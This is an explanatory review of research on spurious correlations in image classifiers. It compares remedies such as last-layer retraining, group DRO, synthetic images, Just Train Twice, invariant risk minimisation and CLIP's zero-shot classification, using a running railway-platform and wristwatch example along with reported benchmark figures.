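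Group DRO also seems to work largely through the last layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained one network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and another with group DRO, then gave both a new last layer. This raised the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. If group DRO had improved what the earlier layers learned about birds, its network should have stayed ahead. The choice of network and its earlier training mattered more. ConvNeXt, a newer network, reached 97% with ordinary training and a new last layer.

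Retraining achieves little unless the images are balanced across groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that retraining helped even on images with the old, unequal groups. Their experiments didn't support their first hypothesis, that retraining helps because the network has not yet fitted the held-out images. Retraining was much better than ordinary training when the held-out images had a more even mix of groups than the training set, but no better when the mix was the same. The earlier successes came from methods that had evened out the groups indirectly, for example by giving extra weight to images the network got wrong.

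The platform developers would therefore need to find enough exceptions. A random fifth of their photographs would provide about ten from each small group. That would give them a balanced set of only 40 photographs to set the last layer's weights for 2,048 numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues deal with small sets by using a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and by averaging ten last layers trained on different balanced selections. But each selection would contain the same ten platforms without a watch. Collecting a hundred new photographs of such platforms to retrain the last layer would take much less work than collecting 900 to retrain the whole network.

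Published gains also depend heavily on how carefully the researchers tuned the baseline network. For ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the studies above report worst-group accuracies from 60.0% to 85.5%, while their best results for reweighting, group DRO and last-layer retraining all fall between 87% and 93%. Any of these remedies can therefore appear to give a large or small improvement.

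### When the watch and the platform share a feature

Several findings count against the simple reading of these results, that a network has separate features for the cue and the object and needs only new weights for them. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Markosyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2023) tried to remove background information from the numbers that trained networks produce for Waterbirds images. This was difficult even with full knowledge of the backgrounds, because the same numbers also carried information about the birds. Reducing the weight of such an *entangled* feature in the last layer also loses some of the evidence about the bird.

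Chew and Wang measured the effect on stacked images with a digit above and an object below. They replaced one half of an image at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. They then calculated

reliance on the object = change from replacing the object / (change from replacing the object + change from replacing the digit).

This was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. A network trained on images where the digit predicted nothing reached 95.6%, so retraining removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit.

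Chew and Wang attribute most of the entanglement to an averaging step in convolutional networks. Just before the last layer, each feature is a grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture. A feature may respond to the digit in the upper cells and to the object in the lower ones, and averaging the grid into one number mixes the two. Chew and Wang replaced this average with a weighted one, whose weights depend on the picture. They trained the weights together with the new last layer on balanced images, and reliance on the object rose to 95.2%.

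The improvement in accuracy was smaller. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the images that contradict the cue rose from 73.3% to 74.6%, still below group DRO's 76.7%. The method also needs the cue and the object to be in different parts of the image, and it brought almost no benefit when the cue was a digit's colour. It might therefore help with a watch on a wrist, but not with the compression setting of the railway company's archive, which affects every pixel.

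Earlier training on ImageNet may explain part of the original success. In Chew and Wang's main comparison, the networks were trained from scratch, and a new last layer raised accuracy on Waterbirds by about 6 points, from 67.4% to 73.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet-trained network gained 18 points. The studies used different networks and slightly different measures, but the contrast suggests that much of the ImageNet-trained network's knowledge about birds came from that earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues did find recoverable core features in networks without earlier training, though mostly on simpler images.

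Retraining only the last layer also reduces reliance on texture, but much less than training the whole network does. When shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 chooses the shape in 21.4% of the cases where it chooses one of the two. That figure rose to 34.0% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on such images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) likewise concludes that, on medical images, retraining the last layer can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to the cue.

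### Edited and synthetic photographs

The developers can also create the photographs they lack by editing the ones they have. Suppose they erase the watch from 450 of the 950 platform pictures that show it, and paste it into 450 of the 950 other scenes that don't. Each class then has 500 pictures with the watch and 500 without, and no pictures have been discarded. But editing leaves traces. Traces of erasure appear only in platform pictures and traces of pasting only in the other scenes, so a network that can detect them could use them to tell the classes apart.

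| Photographs | Platforms | Other scenes | Share of platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, watch in view | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| Unedited, no watch | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Edited, watch in view | 0 | 450 | 0% |
| Edited, no watch | 450 | 0 | 100% |

The watch still predicts the label very well in the unedited photographs, so the network can keep relying on it there and learn a separate rule for edited ones. Users will send only unedited photographs, so the network would then still rely on the watch in use.

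Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove a general version of this in *From Fake to Real*. No matter how many synthetic images a developer adds to an unbalanced collection, the label will still depend on the combination of the cue and the image's source (real or synthetic), because the real images remain unbalanced. The proof assumes that the two sources differ, which they usually do because image generators leave faint patterns that a network can recognise.

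Qraitem and colleagues train the network in two stages, first only on synthetic images in equal-sized groups and then only on real images. Within each stage all images come from the same source, so the network can't use the source to predict the label. They tested this on photographs of big dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, each with a typical background, and generated the synthetic images with Stable Diffusion. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over several strengths of correlation, was 30.6% with real images alone, 59.5% when synthetic images filled up the small groups and the network trained on the mixture, and 72.6% with the two-stage method. Reversing the stages gave 59.6%.

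The second stage can undo some of the benefit, because the real images still contain the correlation. Using reweighting or group DRO in that stage added about three points across the three data sets in the study. The results also depend heavily on whether the generator produces what the developers ask for. On a set of face photographs, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% when the synthetic images had equal groups and 69.6% when they had the same imbalance as the real ones. Platforms without a watch should be easy to generate, but beach scenes with one exact type of watch on someone's wrist may be harder.

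Developers who edit their own photographs can replace images instead of adding them, which the proof does not cover. They could leave 50 photographs in each group unedited and edit the other 900 in each class so that half of those 900 show the watch. The watch would then be uncorrelated with the class among both the edited and the unedited photographs. Every edited photograph should have one patch erased and one object pasted in, so that the type of edit doesn't indicate the class.

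### Letting the classifier choose the edits

The developers' edits change only the cue they have thought of. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation instead uses the classifier's own scores to decide what to change, as in the counterfactual images described earlier. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed it further. It repeats these steps:

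1. A generator alters a training photograph until the classifier changes its answer, for instance from "platform" to "other".
2. A "teacher", who may be a person, compares the two pictures and decides whether the object itself has changed.
3. If the platform is gone, the change of answer was right. If the platform is still there and only the watch is missing, the teacher's label for the new picture is "platform".
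4. The corrected picture joins the training set, and the classifier trains again.

A classifier that relies on the watch thus produces the images needed to correct it, which show platforms without a watch. The teacher has to know what a platform is, but doesn't have to label any groups or suspect that the classifier relies on the watch.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues make three criticisms of methods such as group DRO and last-layer retraining. Group labels are often unavailable. Even with labels, a small group covers too little of the variety in its class, and giving 50 watchless platforms ten times the weight adds no new examples. With more than one cue, the groups become even smaller. The second criticism is the most serious for developers who have already labelled the watch. In the extreme case where every training platform shows the watch, there are no watchless images to reweight, but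 the generator can still make them.

The comparison used five data sets. In the first four, the cue was strongly correlated with the label and only 1,000 images were available. The fifth had 1,507 microscope images of rat ovarian follicles. The task was to tell two stages of development apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but size was an easier clue. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the four groups, with each group counting equally.

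| Task and cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; copyright tag | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer cells; hospital | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| Follicle stage; size | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 83.9 |

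The advantage is largest on the two artificial tasks and smallest on hair colour. A method not in the table, which penalises the network for responding to a labelled cue, did better on the cancer images, scoring 81.3%.

In the comparison, the other methods had perfect group labels, but the counterfactual method had a very good teacher. In most experiments, this was another network trained on additional images without the spurious correlation. Developers who had such images could train their classifier on them directly. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but Bender, Delzer and colleagues tested this only on the squares, with a weaker correlation. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the gains depend on the teacher's knowledge and not on the extra pictures alone.

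The generator matters just as much. With three older generators in place of the best one, accuracy on the cancer images was 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%, no better than with the uncorrected classifier. Some generators tend to make changes that affect few pixels, and others fail to change the classifier's answer or keep producing the same kind of change. If a generator never removes the watch, the teacher cannot correct the classifier's reliance on it.

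## Reducing reliance when the cues are unknown or several

Suppose nobody has noticed the watch. The developers have labeled photographs but no record of which ones show it, so they can't balance the groups. Suppose also, to begin with, that all 1,000 platforms in the training set show the watch and none of the 1,000 other scenes do. Two simple rules then fit the labels equally well.

| Image | "Platform" if it has the edge | "Platform" if it has the watch |
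|---|---|---|
| Training platform (edge and watch) | platform | platform |
| Training scene of another kind (neither) | other | other |
| New platform without the watch | platform | other |
| New beach with the watch | other | platform |

The rules agree on all 2,000 training images and differ only on images outside the training set, so no improvement to the training program could reveal which rule the developers want. The second team, which wanted a watch detector, would have labelled these photographs the same way, with "watch" in place of "platform". A program that receives only pictures and labels therefore has no basis for giving the two teams different classifiers, even though they need opposite answers for a platform without the watch. A method that works for the first team must add something to the data, such as an assumption about which cue is easier to learn, or an answer from a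 person.

Exceptions in the training set don't always show which feature is the intended one, because labels can be wrong and core features can be hidden. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with coloured digits, where either shape or colour could be the intended concept. The data come in equal amounts from two *environments* (sources or conditions). In one version, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the other version, colour agrees 85% of the time in both, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

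Both versions produce the same data once the two environments are mixed. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of images, only colour agrees in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. Yet the stable feature is shape in one version and colour in the other. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture, some other process would produce the same data with different stable features.

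### Learning from a first network's mistakes

One common assumption is that a network learns the spurious cue before the core features. If so, the images it gets wrong early in training are mostly the exceptions, and a program can find them without knowing what the cue is. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this into a simple method:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
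2. List the training images it gets wrong.
3. Put several copies of each listed image into the training set and train a new network on the result.

The original platform set has 100 exceptions to the watch rule, and a first network that followed the rule would get exactly those 100 images wrong. With 19 copies of each, every group would have 950 images, without anyone having labelled the watches.

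Real lists are more mixed. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of its list of mistakes, which was still far above their 1.2% share of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO, which uses group labels for every training image. On CelebA's hair-colour task, the figures were 47.2%, 81.1% and 88.9%. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image on the Waterbirds list with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the choice of images within each group mattered little.

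The timing of step 1 matters more. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the list is empty. The list is also empty if every training platform shows the watch and no other scene does. If the first network learns the edge instead of the watch, its mistakes will mostly be on difficult or wrongly labelled photographs. Twenty wrong labels, with 19 copies of each, would then count as much as 380 correct ones.

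In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested the underlying assumption by reversing the task. They trained some networks to name digits and others to name the digits' colours, using images in which each digit nearly always had its own colour. On images where colour and digit were unrelated, the digit networks scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for those trained on such images. The colour networks scored almost 100% after either kind of training. The correlation did harm only when the accompanying cue was easier to learn than the target. In those cases, the loss on images that fitted the cue fell quickly, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell.

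Their method trains two networks side by side. For the first, it replaces the usual loss with

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*,

where *p* is the score for the correct class and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies each image's usual influence on the network by *p*^*q*, so images that the network already gets right count for more. If *q* is 1, an image with a score of 95% gets 19 times the multiplier of one with a score of 5%, which strengthens the network's early preference for the cue. The second network gives each image a weight of

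first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss).

Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 50% on every image, for a loss of 0.69. If the first network gives the correct label 5% on a platform without the watch, its loss is 3.00 and the image's weight is 0.81. If it gives the correct label 95% on a platform with the watch, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.07. The second network therefore learns mainly from the exceptions. In a test on coloured digits, where colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this method raised accuracy on images with unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%, slightly above group DRO's 59.7%.

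A first network's answers can also serve as a rough substitute for labels of the cue. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses them to decide which images a second network should treat as similar. For example, if the first network calls a platform with the watch "platform", the program pairs that image with platforms that the first network calls "other", most of which presumably lack the watch. It also selects beaches and kitchens that the first network calls "platform", most of which presumably show the watch. The second network learns to classify all the images and to represent the platforms by similar lists of numbers, which differ from those for the beaches and kitchens.

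With one matching image and one contrasting image, the extra loss is

−ln [*e*^(*s*/*τ*) / (*e*^(*s*/*τ*) + *e*^(*d*/*τ*))],

where *s* is the similarity to the matching image, *d* is the similarity to the contrasting one, and *τ* is a setting. With *τ* at 0.5, the loss is 1.46 if the photograph resembles the beach with the watch more than the other platform (*s* = 0.2, *d* = 0.8), and 0.26 if the similarities are the other way round. Training therefore favours features that all platforms share.

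Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, against 81.1% for Just Train Twice, and its average over four data sets was within 0.9 points of group DRO's. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a class's worst group can do than the class as a whole. The limit falls as the network represents the groups more similarly, but it includes a term that is large for small groups. The method still needs images that break the pattern, such as platforms without the watch, because it has nothing to pair if the first network labels every platform correctly. If the first network misses platforms because the images are dark rather than because the watch is absent, the second network will learn to treat day and night alike and may go on using the watch.

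### Rules that hold across environments

Another assumption is that a spurious correlation varies from one source of images to another, while the link between the core features and the label stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows from two countries. In one country, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, compared with 90% in the other. The difference suggests that the pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Developers usually shuffle all their images together before training, which discards this information.

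Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources separate. It looks for features on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. In practice, the training program minimises the sum, over all environments, of

loss + *λ* × (slope of the loss as *w* changes, at *w* = 1)².

Here *w* is a number that multiplies the network's scores, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If moving *w* away from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the network's scores are too cautious or too confident there, and the penalty is positive.

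Suppose the platform photographs come from two archives, and the watch agrees with the label 97% of the time in one and 93% in the other. If a network relies on the watch and is 95% confident throughout, its loss would be lowest with *w* at 1.18 in the first archive and 0.88 in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. A network that relies on core features which are right 80% of the time in both archives can avoid the penalty by being 80% confident throughout. With a large enough *λ*, the program selects the core features even though their ordinary loss is higher.

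The developers have to know which archive each photograph came from, but they don't have to know about the watch. The method fails if the watch is equally reliable in both archives. It can also wrongly penalise the core features, for instance if crowding makes the platform edge harder to see in one archive than in the other.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that two archives would rarely be enough. They analysed a simplified model with unlimited data from each environment. With linear classifiers, IRM finds the right solution only if there are more environments than features that vary between them. Otherwise, a rule that uses only the varying features can satisfy IRM's requirement and have a lower loss than the best rule based on core features. For nonlinear networks, they constructed a rule that nearly satisfies the requirement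 and looks almost perfect in training, but is wrong on almost every image if the correlation reverses.

Lin and colleagues compared several methods on two sets of coloured digits, one for each of their two scenarios. The spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of the test images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses a first network's predictions to infer the environments.

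| Method | Told the environments? | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL assumes that the feature the first network prefers is the spurious one. This assumption is right when shape is the core feature but badly wrong when colour is. Only IRM did well on both sets, because it had labels showing which environment each image came from. Lin and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where the environments are unknown but each image has some other record, such as a date or location. Their program uses the record to divide the images into the environments that give the largest penalty, then trains the network to reduce that penalty. In their tests it performed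 about as well as IRM with the true environments. It would help with the watch only if the watch's link to platforms changed with the date or location.

Results on photographs are less encouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods for *domain generalisation*, which train on several environments to work in a new one. Ordinary training performed about as well as these methods on average across seven data sets when all were carefully tuned, as Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues recount in *Spawrious* (2023). Earlier gains may have come partly from poorly tuned baselines. But most of these data sets were not designed around a spurious correlation. Some tested whether networks trained on photographs could recognise cartoons, a task that may be impossible to learn from photographs alone.

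Lynch and colleagues built a test with explicit correlations, using 152,064 generated pictures of four dog breeds in front of six kinds of background. In the "one-to-one" versions, each breed has its own background in 97% of the pictures from one training environment and 87% of those from the other. In the test pictures, every breed appears on a background it never had in training.

The "many-to-many" versions link pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the hardest one, bulldogs and dachshunds always appear on beaches or in snow during training, and Labradors and corgis always appear in mountains or deserts. The test pictures swap the two pairs of backgrounds. A network has to use the dog's appearance to tell a bulldog from a dachshund, but it can use the background to rule out the other two breeds. The training set contains no exceptions to this pattern, so methods that search for exceptions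 won't find any.

All the networks scored 98% to 99% on new pictures that had the same correlations as the training pictures. On the real test, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 70.2% over six versions. IRM averaged 71.9%, group DRO 72.6%, and CORAL, which makes the statistics of the network's features similar in all environments, 77.5%. On the hardest many-to-many version, ordinary training scored 58.7% and the best method 68.9%. With the smaller ResNet-18, IRM was the worst method on average, at 60.6%, against 63.1% for ordinary training.

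Careful tuning removed the differences in the 2020 comparison, but not here. However, Lynch and colleagues chose the final combinations of breeds and backgrounds based on how ordinary training performed on them, which may exaggerate the disadvantage of ordinary training.

### Asking a person to choose between rules

A program can learn several possible rules and let a person decide which is right. Concept extrapolation, an idea from AI alignment research, does this, as do related methods. They train two or more networks that all fit the labelled images but differ as much as possible on a second, unlabelled collection.

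In the platform example, the second collection could be pictures that users have sent in. The training program lowers the networks' loss on the 2,000 labelled photographs and also rewards them for disagreeing on the users' pictures. If one network relies on the watch, the other can disagree with it by relying on the platform edge. The developers then label some of the pictures on which the two disagree, such as an ordinary platform without a watch. One correct label is enough to reject one of two rules. Three are enough to narrow eight rules to one if each picture splits the remaining rules evenly.

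Like the counterfactual method described earlier, in which a person answers questions about generated images, this can work even when every training platform shows the watch. But the unlabelled pictures must include platforms without the watch or other scenes with it. If they come from the same collection as the training photographs, the edge rule and the watch rule always give the same predictions.

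The intended rule must also be among those the networks learn. A pair of networks could satisfy the training program even if one follows the watch and the other follows the railway uniform. Both would then miss an empty platform, which would reveal their faults without providing a network that works. Training more networks makes it more likely that one has learned to use the platform edge, but it also gives the person more pictures to judge. Two networks can also disagree because they have memorised meaningless details of the pictures, in which case the developers learn nothing about either rule.

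### Group labels in the choice of settings

Methods that learn from a first network's mistakes don't need group labels to train, but their developers have usually used them to choose settings. Just Train Twice requires choosing when to stop training the first network and how many times to copy each image it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tested choosing by average accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images in per cent.

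| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Ordinary training scored 72.6% and 47.2% when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Both methods did worse than that when their settings were chosen by average accuracy. Much of their advantage therefore depends on information that a team wouldn't have if it had never noticed the watch.

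A small number of labels can be enough. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a validation set of about 120 images, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Labelling the images is therefore a minor obstacle compared with knowing what to label.

Recent papers state this dependence on group labels more openly. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies Just Train Twice, Correct-N-Contrast and EIIL as supervised by group labels in validation, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) marks which methods use group labels in training, validation or both. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method compared uses group labels to choose the final network, even those that train without them.

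Some methods also train on the labelled validation images. *ProME* (2026) learns its features without group labels, then fits the last layer to validation images with equal-sized groups. Compared with fitting that layer to balanced training images, this raised worst-group accuracy by 18.7 points on Waterbirds but only 1.8 points on CelebA. The smallest training group in Waterbirds has far fewer images than the smallest in CelebA, so the extra labelled images help most where exceptions are rare.

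Even correct group labels are a poor guide if the validation set contains very few exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this with sets of 1,000 images in which the cue was very strongly linked to the class. Each of the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. With two images, a network that recognises 60% of a group has a 36% chance of a perfect score, and one that recognises 80% has the same chance of missing at least one.

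Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain group labels automatically by clustering attribution maps, as in the study of the horse photographs. In the hair-colour task, where the cue was gender, the clusters gave no usable labels. In other tasks, the labels for the small groups were often poor, and in the worst case only 20% were right. For the microscope images of follicles, replacing the true labels with automatic ones lowered accuracy averaged over the groups from 82.7% to 76.1% for last-layer retraining and from 79.2% to 73.5% for group DRO. But group DRO sometimes did better with the worse labels, which they attribute mainly to the tiny validation groups.

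The counterfactual method scored highest in six of their nine tests without using group labels. But its teacher was again a network trained on balanced data, and Bender is one of the method's inventors. On one of the two versions of the cancer task, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with the method. The comparison didn't include Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, Correct-N-Contrast or IRM, so it doesn't show how well these would work with so few exceptions.

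Other recent work suggests using a steadier measure than worst-group accuracy when data are scarce. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning for many groups in general, finds that choosing settings by overall loss is then often more reliable. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends averaging accuracy over the three worst groups when there are many groups. In one of its tests, even choosing by ordinary accuracy gave slightly better worst-group results than choosing by worst-group accuracy. This seems to contradict the collapse that Liu and colleagues observed, but their validation sets had enough exceptions to make worst-group accuracy informative, while developers with only two exceptions per group have no good measure to choose by.

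### Two cues at once

Most of these experiments involve a single spurious cue. Real platform photographs might have several, such as the watch and the railway uniform. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* examines what happens when a method corrects only one of them.

In its UrbanCars data set, each picture shows a car in the centre, a background and another object on the right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear at the same rates with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows. The two cues are independent within each class, so of the 4,000 training pictures in a class, 3,610 have both usual cues, 190 have only an unusual background, 190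 have only an unusual object and 10 have both unusual.

The researchers first measured accuracy on test pictures weighted to match the proportions in the training data. They then recorded how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both were unusual.

| Method | Accuracy, training proportions (%) | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
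| Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Discarding, background labelled | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Discarding, object labelled | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

A network trained in the ordinary way does fairly well when one cue is unusual but gets only 28.4% of pictures right when both are. Correcting for one cue greatly reduces the errors from that cue but increases those from the other. For example, when the researchers discarded pictures to balance the objects, the drop in accuracy from an unusual background grew from 15 points to 60. Last-layer retraining had a similar but milder effect.

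The paper describes this as one shortcut growing stronger when a method suppresses another. Part of the effect could arise without that growth, because two cues can cancel each other. Suppose the car multiplies the odds of the right class by 4, and each cue multiplies the odds of the class it suggests by 19. For an urban car with an urban background and a cow beside it, the cues cancel, and the car determines the answer. If training removes the background's influence, the cow outweighs the car by 19 to 4, even though the cow's weight is the same as before. The changes in accuracy don't distinguish this from a real increase in reliance on the object. Either way, the correction creates new errors on pictures that contain the unusual object.

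Labelling both cues avoids the trade-off but divides the pictures into eight groups, the smallest with only ten pictures each. Discarding pictures until all groups are that size leaves 80 of 8,000. Accuracy with the groups in their training proportions then dropped to 71.1%.

Methods that learn from a first network's mistakes also shifted errors from one cue to the other. When the first network in Just Train Twice trained for one pass through the data, accuracy fell by 8.1 points with an unusual background and 13.3 with an unusual object. With two passes, it fell by 23.3 and 5.3. EIIL showed an even larger reversal. After one pass, the first network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two, they matched each in about 71%. Its mistakes therefore mainly exposed the background at first and the object later, and no single stopping point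 exposed both well. The researchers chose when to stop the final training by worst-group accuracy on balanced validation pictures, so these methods failed even with help from group labels.

Standard alterations to the training pictures can also have side effects. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, reduced the loss from an unusual object to 4.8 points but tripled the loss from an unusual background to 45.0 points.

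### The watermark on the cartons

The same paper reports a naturally occurring spurious cue in ImageNet. Many of the training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the validation photographs of cartons has one. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

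The researchers put a transparent watermark, Chinese characters that mean "shortcut", on every validation image to test whether the watermark mattered. On this set, ImageNet-W, ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, to 88%. The network had missed many ordinary cartons because a familiar mark was absent, which is the same error as missing a platform without the watch. The effect did not depend on the exact words, so the network was responding to the presence of a watermark rather than a particular factory's name.

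The watermark also caused errors in other classes. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it labelled a goldfish "carton". But the average score for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, much less than the 26.7-point drop in accuracy, so the watermark probably caused many errors in other ways, for instance by obscuring the object in the middle of the picture.

Trade-offs between cues also appear on ImageNet, but most are small. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures reduced its reliance on texture, but the gain in carton accuracy from adding a watermark rose from 30 to 36 points, which suggests more reliance on watermarks. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so six points amounts to three images. Training with added watermarks cut the overall accuracy loss on ImageNet-W from 25.4 points to 5.8, and the loss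 from mismatched backgrounds rose only from 5.2 to 5.3. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that correcting one cue makes another more harmful.

The paper's own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains one last layer on unaltered images and a separate one for each kind of alteration, such as changed backgrounds or added watermarks. A further layer estimates which kind of alteration a new image most resembles and weights the other layers' scores accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the losses to 2.1 points for an unusual background, 2.7 for an unusual object and 5.9 for both. On ImageNet, it improved on ordinary training for watermarks, textures and backgrounds at once. Developers don't need to know which training images contain a cue, but they must anticipate each kind of cue, including the watch in the platform classifier, and have a way to alter it.

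## Whether larger and broader models escape the problem

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from between a thousand and about a million labelled photographs. Newer models train on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, which show platforms with and without every sort of watch. A watch is almost no help in predicting whether one of these pictures shows a platform, so relying on it does little to improve a model's accuracy. The pictures also come with captions instead of single class labels such as "platform". A caption such as "checking my watch on platform 4" names the watch and the platform separately.

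CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusts both so that a picture's list resembles the list for its own caption more than the lists for other captions. To classify a photograph, a developer writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a railway platform" and "A photo of a beach". CLIP compares the picture's list with each sentence's list by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It then picks the class whose sentence has the highest value. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled photographs for the task. The platform developers could therefore use CLIP without training it on their 2,000 photographs, and so avoid teaching it those photographs'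 correlation between the platform and the watch.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and tested it on seven image collections that differ from ImageNet in naturally occurring ways. ImageNet classifiers lose accuracy on such collections, and CLIP reduced the loss by up to 75%. One reason could be that a model can't exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet if it never trained on ImageNet. When the researchers fitted a new last layer to ImageNet's training photographs, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly. They couldn't say with confidence whether the gain came from spurious correlations. Moayeri and colleagues also found that CLIP became less robust after this kind of fitting. Developers who adapted CLIP to their own 2,000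 platform photographs might therefore reintroduce the reliance on the watch.

The variety of the pictures seems to matter more than the captions. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models trained on large web collections are robust to these shifts, while those trained on ImageNet photographs with captions are not. Text can still help when a collection is skewed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance when training image classifiers improved their results on Waterbirds and on a skewed version of CelebA.

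### Regularities of web photographs

Photographs on the web have regularities of their own. Polar bears usually appear on snow, and many pictures of railway platforms presumably include a train. If 80% of them do, the share will be about the same in a million pictures as in ten thousand. A model trained on them might recognise platforms without watches and still miss platforms without trains. Image generators show how strongly photographers' habits can influence a model. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 generators for three clocks or watches without specifying a time. In 67% of the images, all three showed 10:10, the usual time in advertisements.

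Radford and colleagues, who built CLIP, warned that it can exploit spurious correlations present in both its training and test pictures. They also called it naive to hope that a large enough collection would cover everything. CLIP classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels, and they found almost no similar images when they searched its training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was mostly limited to natural distribution shifts.

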